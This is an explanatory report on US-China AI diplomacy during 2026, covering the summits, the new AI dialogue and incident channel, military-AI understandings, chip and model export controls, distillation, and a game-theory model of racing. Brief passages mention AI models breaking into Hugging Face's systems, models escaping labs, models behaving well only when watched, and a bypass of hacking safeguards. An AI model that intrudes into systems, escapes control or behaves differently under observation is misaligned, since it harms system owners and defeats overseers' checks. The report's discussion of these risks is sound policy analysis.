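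A channel to Beijing met less resistance, probably because it required nothing of the labs. American and Chinese officials quietly discussed reviving the idea, which Xi and his foreign minister had supported at Woodside in 2023. On May 10, a senior American official told reporters, "We should establish a channel of communication on that matter", but added that nobody had decided what form it would take. People in the AI industry were advising the administration to seek deals on specific risks, like the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons, instead of one broad agreement.

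The Mythos model put AI safety on the agenda of the Beijing summit, which was going to happen anyway. People had been speculating for months about what the two presidents might agree there, according to DigiChina's forum of specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

The Treasury took charge partly because Bessent, the official most worried about the banks, was already negotiating with China on trade and regularly met senior Chinese officials. The State Department and the National Security Council had led the American side in Geneva in 2024. Moving AI into the economic talks gave it a channel that both governments were already using, but it also put AI safety in the same talks as the dispute over chips.

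### Beijing, May 2026

During Trump's visit to China from May 13 to 15, Lawder reported that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors. This was probably the easiest safety subject to agree on, because neither government wants a gang to be able to shut down its banks, and neither would have to limit its own labs or hackers to prevent it.

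The presidents signed nothing on AI. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together" on guardrails, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. When asked which ones, he said "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". The two countries had only ever agreed on one specific limit on AI, the sentence about nuclear weapons, so we can learn very little from his answer about what they discussed.

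The clearest public result came a few days later, on May 19, when Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He announced no date or agenda. The planned protocol does not appear in China's list of outcomes from the September summit or in the White House's passage on AI.

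The dialogue began four months later. In July, Reuters reported that the governments were planning it for around the time of Xi's visit to Washington. Asia Times (2026) listed its two main subjects as the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property, which for the Americans largely means preventing distillation. Also in July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so officials had a real incident to consider as well as the possible misuse of Mythos.

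### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent met China's vice premier for economic affairs, He Lifeng, in New York on the weekend before Xi's visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussions as part of their regular economic and trade consultations. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, the two sides also discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats.

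These talks were the two countries' first dialogue on AI under Trump. Biden's officials had held one in Geneva two years earlier, though China's commerce ministry called the new talks the first.

In public, Trump argued against new limits on AI. On September 22, he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. Two days later, just before his summit with Xi, he posted that AI would be a big topic. He said he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. The only guardrail he named was the US Department of Justice.

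A few hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) notes that this was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

Trump's description of China's position was partly right. When Amodei called for a slowdown earlier that month, both governments initially rejected deliberately restricting AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China win, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering to help the United States win. Both sides made these accusations even though Amodei headed an American company that would also have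 had to slow down.

But "exactly where it is" means something different in each country. Chinese companies already have to register and test their models, while American reviews before release were voluntary. Xi's phrase also sets a standard that a government could fail to meet, though he didn't explain how anyone would check. Neither president proposed new limits on the labs, so they disagreed less on that question than their words suggest. They disagreed more about whether to admit publicly that losing control of AI was a danger.

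Xi had diplomatic reasons to sound responsible. The day before, speakers at the UN Security Council, where the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also appeared, had used very similar language about human control. As Roytburg points out, Xi's language let Beijing look more careful than Washington, while Trump claimed that Beijing shared his hands-off approach.

### What the two governments wrote

The White House published its account late on September 25, as The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) followed the next day. ChinaTechNews quotes the two passages on AI together, which makes the differences easy to see:

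| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
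| Incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

Since "SI" here means AI in general, the two governments were describing the same dialogue and channel. Both texts refer to a "next" exchange, which suggests officials counted the New York talks as the first.

The White House announced that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese list includes no such agreement and continues to use "AI". Xi may have politely gone along with Trump's term in conversation without intending to adopt it. Whatever happened, the discrepancy is a good reason for caution when one government reports what the other has agreed to.

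Neither passage includes Xi's "human control" or Trump's wish to leave AI where it is. The governments promised to talk about risks and benefits, a phrase broad enough to suit both people who think AI could kill everyone and people who mainly want to sell it. They did not promise to test models, limit training or share information about any particular danger.

The incident channel was the most practical new agreement, but Berkowitz points out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what one country would tell the other. Almost two months later, the governments still had not publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

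The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Such communication could matter for AI too, because a country that discovers an AI model inside its networks may not know whether it escaped from a lab or was sent by a foreign military.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described no major breakthroughs at the summit. But Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the agency that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management looked like an attempt to make the calm more durable. This is plausible, because if all goes well, officials who meet regularly can keep working on a problem after the presidents have lost interest. But the Geneva talks were also supposed to be the first of several, and only a second and third meeting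 will show whether this dialogue is different.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. In a speech nine days earlier, Bessent said the new dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also spoke of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", which was close to Xi's language in September.

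Exchanging testing methods would be more useful than exchanging views. If an American evaluator found a reliable way to catch a model that behaves well only when it's being watched, Chinese labs could use the method without learning how to build a better model. Methods for testing hacking ability are harder to share, since a good test may also show an attacker what to try. Bessent didn't specify which methods he meant.

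China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), said the two countries would draw up an action plan for a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", the phrase they had used since May. It again called for keeping AI "always under human control". Two months earlier, Trump had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, but Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that he said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. He gave no details.

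Bessent gave the most specific news after he returned to Washington. On November 20, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on the use of AI in war, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI, again meaning AI in general, should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

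One of these commitments is stricter than the other. Some warships have guns that can automatically shoot down an incoming missile, because a person would be too slow. Using AI to run such a gun might break a rule that humans must be involved in any military decision. It would probably comply with the narrower rule, which covers only major military actions, because shooting down one missile is hardly a major action. Both militaries could accept the narrower rule much more easily, but Bessent didn't explain which one the presidents had in mind.

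The Lima agreement of 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while Bessent's version of the Shenzhen agreement would extend to conventional war and perhaps to cyberattacks. But both governments published the Lima sentence in the same words. The Shenzhen agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

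Bessent was in China for the trip and had little reason to invent the agreement, so the presidents probably did say something like this. His account also fits what Xi had been saying in public. But the disagreement over the name "SI" shows how easily one side can hear more than the other meant. Until Beijing publishes its own version, this is better described as an understanding reported by Washington than as an agreement.

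### What is still only a plan?

Trump and Xi held all three summits planned for May to November, but officials have yet to carry out most of what the two leaders announced there.

| Event or agreement | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Beijing summit, May 13–15 | Took place, and the presidents agreed to start a dialogue |
| Bessent and He in New York, September | Took place, and included the first AI dialogue under Trump |
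| Washington summit, September 23–25 | Took place, and both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel |
| Next exchange of the SI Dialogue, November | No public confirmation of a separate session |
| Shenzhen summit, November 19 | Took place, and Bessent reported an understanding on military AI |
| Incident channel | Agreed, with no public sign that it is working |
| Protocol on non-state actors | Expected in May, and missing from the September outcomes |
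| Trump and Xi at the G20 in Miami, December | Expected |

Officials may have decided to count the Shenzhen summit as the November exchange. Bessent had said that the summit would "advance" the dialogue, and the White House's wording, "by November", didn't require a separate meeting. If so, the dialogue consisted of AI discussions attached to economic talks and a summit, with no known separate meeting of specialists. That would be less than Biden's officials managed in Geneva, where the two sides met specifically to discuss AI.

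The next chance is the G20 summit of large economies, which Trump is hosting at his golf resort near Miami. According to the Chinese list from September, each president intended to attend the other's summit, and Trump has already gone to the one in Shenzhen. An announcement that specialists had met, or that the incident channel had been tested, would be a better result for AI safety than another broad statement.

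Relations between the two countries could still deteriorate. New American limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed these limits among the main threats to the détente, along with an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington. The AI talks depend on warm relations between the two presidents and on a truce in their trade war, so they could end for reasons unrelated to AI.

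### Did the American lead bring China to the table?

During the Beijing summit, Bessent said that China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he didn't think there would be any talks if China were leading. Lawder quotes him as saying that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the AI models and then "roll those out to the world".

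On this view, a lead in AI makes a rival willing to talk, so the United States should protect its lead even if its main concern is safety. A government that accepted this would be reluctant to slow its labs down, because it could lose both the race and the talks.

The rival explanation is that Mythos alarmed both governments. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* attributes the preparations for the May talks to "shared alarm" in Washington and Beijing. Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, thought Mythos had also given Chinese leaders more urgency and a greater stake in the talks.

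Chinese commentators reversed Bessent's argument, claiming that Washington asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. Each side's supporters therefore had a flattering account in which the other side entered the talks out of weakness. Such accounts help win domestic support for the talks, especially among people who see any cooperation with a rival as a concession, but they are poor evidence of why officials acted.

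The main problem with Bessent's explanation is that a fairly steady American lead can't, on its own, explain why the talks stopped and started. The lead has averaged about seven months since 2023, and it was much the same in the spring of 2026. Over that period, the two countries held one fruitless meeting in Geneva, stopped talking entirely, and then started again.

The American lead in AI does not explain why Washington became interested either, because the United States was ahead throughout 2025 and the Trump administration showed no interest in a dialogue. The best explanation for its change of mind is alarm in April 2026, when an American model posed a threat to American banks. Better relations with China provided the occasion for talks, but Trump and Xi had also met in October 2025 without starting a dialogue on AI.

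Bessent's argument is stronger when applied to Beijing. Mythos showed Chinese leaders what being seven months behind could mean. An American company had a tool that might break into their networks, and they had nothing comparable. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, said many Chinese technologists were impressed by the model "to the point of despair". Chinese leaders could have been alarmed mainly because the model was American, in which case their alarm would have been almost entirely a reaction to the American lead.

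But a country that is behind doesn't simply accept the leader's terms. Remler and others warn that Beijing has often used its weaker position to win concessions, as they believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization and when it negotiated with the Obama administration over hacking. Whether or not its lead gave it the power to dictate terms, Washington hadn't done so by September. The two governments had promised to exchange views as equals, and the passages on AI didn't mention American best practices or values.

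The Cold War also gives little support to the idea that talks need an American lead. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, when the Americans had far more nuclear weapons, but they did so because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both of them the year before. The Americans kept talking as their lead disappeared, and the agreements became more substantial. The two countries signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

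The two explanations predict different outcomes if the danger grows but the lead stays the same. If the best open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, and that lag also holds for models that labs keep private, a Chinese lab could soon publish a model as good at hacking as Mythos was in April. The United States would be just as far ahead, but any criminal could download the model. If alarm drives the talks, both governments should then become more eager to make the incident channel work, whereas not much should change if the lead drives them.

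A Chinese lab could also catch up completely. Bessent's argument implies that the talks would then stop, either because Beijing would lose interest or because Washington could no longer set the terms. If the talks continued, his argument would be wrong. Public tests can't yet settle whether he is right, because even Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind the strongest American models at hacking.

Records of the quiet discussions before the May summit would be more direct evidence. They might show which government first asked for the channel, and whether Chinese officials talked mostly about accidents and criminals or about what the United States itself might do with Mythos. Chinese requests for chips wouldn't settle the question, since Beijing would want chips whether or not it was alarmed.

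The first use of the incident channel may reveal more about the two governments' motives than their speeches do. If China joined only because it was behind, it would want to hear about American accidents and keep quiet about its own. If Beijing instead reported that a Chinese lab had lost control of a model, it would be giving a rival embarrassing information to help address a shared danger. Washington would face the same choice the next time an American model broke into someone's systems.

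## How are chips and access to AI models used in bargaining?

The United States has traded access to chips for rare earths and calmer trade relations, but neither it nor China is known to have exchanged such access for a promise about AI safety. The United States also restricted access to AI models for less than three weeks in June 2026, and China published draft controls on model access that October.

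### Why chips?

A lab needs skilled people, data, algorithms and computing power to train a frontier model, and computing power is the easiest for a foreign government to withhold. People can move and algorithms spread through published papers, but chips are physical goods, and a leading lab needs at least tens of thousands of them. Very few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. All three rely on American technology, which gives Washington a legal basis for restricting sales by foreign companies as well as American ones.

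*US-China chip export debate highlights risks for AI leadership* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, called chips a "strategic choke point" at a 2025 debate. Chips are also useful in negotiations because officials can license one buyer, refuse another and reverse either decision within weeks. But every refusal gives China another reason to make its own chips, and the choke point will disappear once those chips are good enough.

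### How did the controls change?

The first broad American controls on advanced chips for China took effect on October 7, 2022, as Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) notes. They covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chip but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek used H800s to train the model behind R1.

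In October 2023, the Biden administration stopped using data exchange speed to decide which chips to restrict, which blocked sales of the H800 to China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much slower at calculation but had plenty of fast memory, so it was good at running trained models. In December 2024, Washington restricted sales of that kind of memory too.

The Trump administration treated the controls as something to trade. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then lifted the block in July, a few days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal on magnets made from rare earths, metals that carmakers and weapons makers need and whose supply China dominates. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had used the H20 restrictions as a bargaining chip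 in trade talks. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China, but by then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025, Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which calculates more than six times as fast as the H20, in return for a 25% cut. Very few H200s had reached China by July 2026, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He was referring to exports to both the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

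Beijing was a large part of the reason H200 sales to China were slow. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, after China approved them case by case. Each company's American license reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland. In November, Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders", which he blamed on China's wish to build its own chip industry. American reluctance is a poor explanation for the slow sales by then, because Kessler had been pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

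On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced new limits on exports to data centers outside China. A Chinese company that can't import a chip can often rent one in another country. The rule covers exports to data centers that provide "significant volumes" of computing power to companies from countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Iran and Russia, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, writes that Lutnick has wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. This makes the rule useful in bargaining because he can tighten or relax it without writing a new one.

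In early December 2026, the rules for American chips were roughly these:

| Chips | Can Chinese companies get them? |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer and better than the H200 | No |
| H200 and some AMD chips | Yes, with an American license, though China also limits H200 imports |
| Advanced chips in foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | The data center's supplier may need an American license |
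| Chips below the American performance limits | Usually yes, unless the buyer is on a US blacklist |

Smuggling makes the rules less strict in practice. At the July hearing, the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga complained that official guidance seemed to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler answered that companies without a license should report themselves, which is unlikely to deter determined smugglers.

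### Do the controls help or backfire?

Supporters of the controls argue that they preserve an American lead, and that a lead is good for safety. If American labs are six months ahead, they could spend two of those months on extra testing and still be in front. Washington would also have more to offer in negotiations.

The best evidence that chip controls slow Chinese labs is what the labs say. Gorman quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Moonshot expects much longer gaps between its major models if it loses its computing power abroad. Companies have some reason to exaggerate when they complain about a rule, but Chinese labs also have a reason not to admit weakness, because they need to reassure investors and customers.

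It is harder to show that the controls have improved safety. Labs can use a lead for testing, but the lead gives them little reason to do so, and competition with other American labs pushes them to build the next model sooner instead.

One argument against the controls is that they speed up Chinese chipmaking. Paul Triolo, a technology strategist who spoke against Gorman at the debate, said they had forced Chinese companies to work together and become more competitive. Chinese chipmakers' large share of their home market fits his claim. China was already worried about its lack of high-end chips in 2017, so it would probably have built up the industry anyway. But losing access to Nvidia's best products gave Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win.

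Beijing rationed the H200 after Trump allowed Chinese companies to buy it, which suggests that selling American chips to China won't keep it dependent on them, as David Sacks hoped. Chinese officials had watched Washington block the H20 and then allow it within three months, and they had probably concluded that they couldn't rely on American supplies. This suggests that export controls encourage Chinese chipmaking, and that lifting them now may not reverse the effect.

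Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If he is right, export controls can slow Chinese labs for years even as they help Chinese chipmakers. The controls could therefore be working now and become less effective later.

The other argument is that controls damage the talks. Susan Thornton, a former American diplomat on Triolo's side of the debate, warned that treating AI competition as zero-sum was dangerous and that the controls had drawn Taiwan into it. Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, is the most sensitive issue between the two countries, and a dispute over AI that involves it could help start a war.

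Controls make talks less productive, but the experience of 2026 suggests that they don't make them impossible. In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials kept bringing up the controls, which got in the way of the talks. But the two governments still started a dialogue in September 2026, and the Shenzhen summit went ahead on the day the new limits took effect.

### Nvidia's part in the bargaining

Nvidia has an interest in selling to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has often been nearby when Trump negotiates. He was in Riyadh with Trump in May 2025 when the United States agreed to sell advanced chips to Gulf states. In October 2025, he attended the business meetings around the APEC summit in South Korea while Trump was there to meet Xi. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had discussed chips, but not Nvidia's Blackwell chips. He also said that China and Nvidia would have to work out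 the sales themselves, with the US government as a sort of referee.

That arrangement leaves out safety. A government can ask for anything in return for a license, including safety commitments, but a company that negotiates its own sales will ask for a good price and a large order. Taking a share of the revenue also gives Washington a financial reason to approve sales that its security officials might oppose.

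In November, a scandal briefly weakened Nvidia's position. Huang resigned after reports about his private life, including a relationship with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major buyer of Nvidia chips. The Commerce and Justice Departments had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 in a wider inquiry into whether foreign companies were diverting Nvidia chips to China. At a Senate hearing in December, a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (December 2026).

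The new limits on foreign data centers came out the week after Huang resigned. The scandal probably affected their timing more than their content, since Kessler had told Congress in July that more rules on chips were coming. It also exposed a split in the administration. Bessent challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room early in November, but played down their differences over chip restrictions after the Shenzhen summit. According to Reuters, he said Trump and Xi had not discussed the allegations.

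Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23, and Trump claimed credit (NPR, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*, November 2026). The affair may still have a lasting effect on the debate about smuggling. In 2025, Huang had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's AI chips. At the December hearing, he testified that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing them (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, December 2026). Nvidia will find it harder to oppose stricter enforcement after this testimony.

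### The dispute over distillation

American labs complain that Chinese rivals get around the chip controls by distilling American models. Copying what a better model has learned takes far less computing power than learning it from scratch. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary busy customer's use.

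Each lab sees only the accounts on its own service, so labs have a good reason to share information. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were doing so to detect distillation, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026). This was unusual for such fierce competitors. Chinese state media called the news evidence of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress".

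The labs present distillation as a threat to national security, and they are partly right. A copied model may have the original's hacking capabilities without its safeguards, and copying also weakens the chip controls. But distillation also takes customers from the labs, so they would want to stop it even if it posed no security threat.

Distillation matters for diplomacy because intellectual property protection was one of the two main subjects planned for the new AI dialogue. American officials used to complain that China brought up chips whenever they wanted to discuss safety. By bringing up distillation, the Americans are adding a commercial grievance of their own. Beijing could offer to punish labs that use fraudulent accounts for distillation, but it would be giving up a cheap way to catch up, so it would presumably want chips or something else in return.

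### Washington cuts off Fable and Mythos

On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Associated Press, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, ABC News, 2026). Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards of the more restricted Mythos 5.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone instead of trying to sort users by nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says that an American official confirmed the order and calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

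According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable's use for hacking. The company called the problem narrow and the order a "misunderstanding". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

In late June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" on the risks, and the government restored some access to Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. In return for regaining access, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, according to a letter from Lutnick that DW described. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026).

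The export order therefore gave the Trump administration leverage over an American lab. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that let labs volunteer their models for security vetting before release. Export law let the administration demand that vetting. There is no sign that the administration asked China for anything, and China had little to lose, because Anthropic doesn't offer its models there. The export order mostly hurt American customers and those in friendly countries.

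The order did show that Washington could withdraw a model worldwide in an afternoon. That power would give it much more leverage over countries whose companies rely on American models than over China.

### China drafts its own controls

On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The plan would ban exports of 14 and require licenses for the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

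*China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights, could need export licenses. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (玉渊谭天) lists other thresholds, including ranking among the world's ten most capable models and exceeding 10^26 computing operations. The Biden administration set the same computing threshold in its controls on model weights, which Trump scrapped before companies had to comply.

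| Treatment in the draft | Main examples in AI |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Models trained on China's most sensitive national data, and agents built mainly for defense, critical infrastructure or core government work |
| License needed | Very large or highly capable models, advanced agents, and designs for some AI chips |
| Automatic license | New open-source releases, and computing centers that Chinese companies build and run abroad |
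| No control | Use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface, and technology that is already public |

Most foreigners who use Chinese AI would notice little change from the revision. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration China requires until the final rules take effect, and could publish models and license them abroad. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it targeted no particular country.

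Some evidence supports that. Work on the draft began in the first half of the year, well before the September summit, according to 玉渊谭天, a social media account that is affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV and so is not a neutral source. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that officials were already talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about limiting foreign access to China's best models. Trivium China, a research firm, observed at the time that Washington was moving to restrict the entry of Chinese models into the United States just as Beijing was moving to restrict their export.

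Even a routine law can be useful in bargaining. According to the same account, China would offer easier terms to members of WAICO, the AI organization it launched in July, which would give other countries a reason to join. The controls may not put much pressure on Washington, however. China's limits on rare earths hurt American manufacturers because they had no other supplier, whereas American companies that lost access to a Chinese model could switch to an American one at a higher price.

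The new rules might even benefit the United States. The commerce ministry said it wanted to stop the misuse of AI, including systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. The rules might let Beijing stop a Chinese lab from publishing the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos. An automatic license wouldn't prevent publication, so the benefit depends on whether officials make exceptions for dangerous models.

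### Has anyone traded chips for safety?

There is no public evidence of such a trade. Biden's officials ruled it out before the Geneva talks. Trump's administration has been far more willing to bargain with chips, but the known returns have been rare earths, revenue and calmer relations. Gregory Meeks, the leading Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip in broader negotiations". He pointed out that the Commerce Department had not added a Chinese company to its main blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

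In June, the department was holding back from blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies because the administration wanted to avoid tension with Beijing. That restraint may have helped the safety talks indirectly, since the two governments were preparing their AI dialogue in the same months and blacklisting China's best-known lab would have been a bad start. But the administration also had a trade truce to protect, which is enough to explain its caution.

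The events of the autumn suggest that controls and safety talks were mostly separate subjects. China proposed its controls three weeks after the dialogue was announced, and the United States restricted foreign data centers on the day of the Shenzhen summit. If either government had promised to ease controls in return for safety talks, these moves would have given the other grounds to walk out, but neither walked out. Bessent also insisted that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

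Keeping chips and safety separate avoids some disputes in the talks and prevents Beijing from withholding safety measures to get more in return. But it also leaves the United States with little to offer when it wants China to make a sacrifice.

A direct trade of chips for safety promises would be hard to make fair, because Beijing could quietly break its promise once the chips were in China, and Washington couldn't take them back. Rented computing power would be better to trade, since an American license could require the data center to cut off a customer. The H200 would be a weak offer because Beijing already turns most of them away. It would probably ask for Blackwell chips or chipmaking machines instead, which would reduce the American lead much more.

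## Does fear of losing the race make governments less willing to cooperate on safety?

Fear of losing the race probably makes governments less willing to slow down their own AI labs, but it doesn't seem to stop them from talking about safety. The argument about slowing down is mostly theoretical. A government can believe AI is very dangerous and still have good reason to race if it also believes losing would be terrible. There is less evidence from real governments, and most of it shows only correlation.

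### The security dilemma

Two countries can end up in an arms race that neither wanted. One arms to protect itself, the other feels threatened and arms in response, and both finish poorer and no safer. Political scientists call this the "security dilemma", which Robert Jervis set out in a 1978 article. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), notes that the problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones.

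This problem is severe for AI because a model that finds flaws in American banks' software so that the banks can fix them could also find flaws in Chinese banks' software. Rendall and colleagues add that governments can't count AI systems as they count planes or missiles. Two countries may therefore disagree about which is stronger, and each could enter a war expecting to win.

The right response to a rival's buildup depends on the reason for it. Reassurance may calm a rival that is afraid, but it gives a rival that wants to dominate time to get ahead. A new data center looks the same from a satellite in both cases, so a cautious government may assume that its rival wants to dominate.

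### A worked example

A simple game shows how fear of losing can outweigh fear of AI. Two countries each choose whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. The numbers are purely illustrative:

- If both hold back, each gets 5.
- If only one races, it wins and gets W, while the other gets −W.
- If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so their expected winnings are zero.
- A catastrophe costs both countries 100 and replaces any other result. Its chance is 5% if one country races and 10% if both do.

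Suppose W is 10. If its rival holds back, a country gets 5 by holding back too. If it races instead, it has a 95% chance of getting 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, which averages 4.5, so holding back is slightly better. But if the rival races, holding back gives −14.5 and racing gives −10, so racing is better. So each country should do whatever it expects the other to do.

If officials come to believe that the winner will dominate the loser, W rises to 50 and racing becomes much better whatever the rival does. The table also includes a more dangerous version of the game, in which the chance of catastrophe is 10% if one country races and 30% if both do.

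| W | Chance of catastrophe if one races / both race | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% / 10% | Hold back 5, race 4.5 | Hold back −14.5, race −10 | Do what the rival does |
| 50 | 5% / 10% | Hold back 5, race 42.5 | Hold back −52.5, race −10 | Race |
| 10 | 10% / 30% | Hold back 5, race −1 | Hold back −19, race −30 | Hold back |
| 50 | 10% / 30% | Hold back 5, race 35 | Hold back −55, race −30 | Race |

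When W is 10, the extra danger is enough to make both countries hold back. When W is 50, both race and each gets −30, although each would have got 5 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. The chance of catastrophe from a single racer would have to rise to 30% to make a country hold back even when its rival does.

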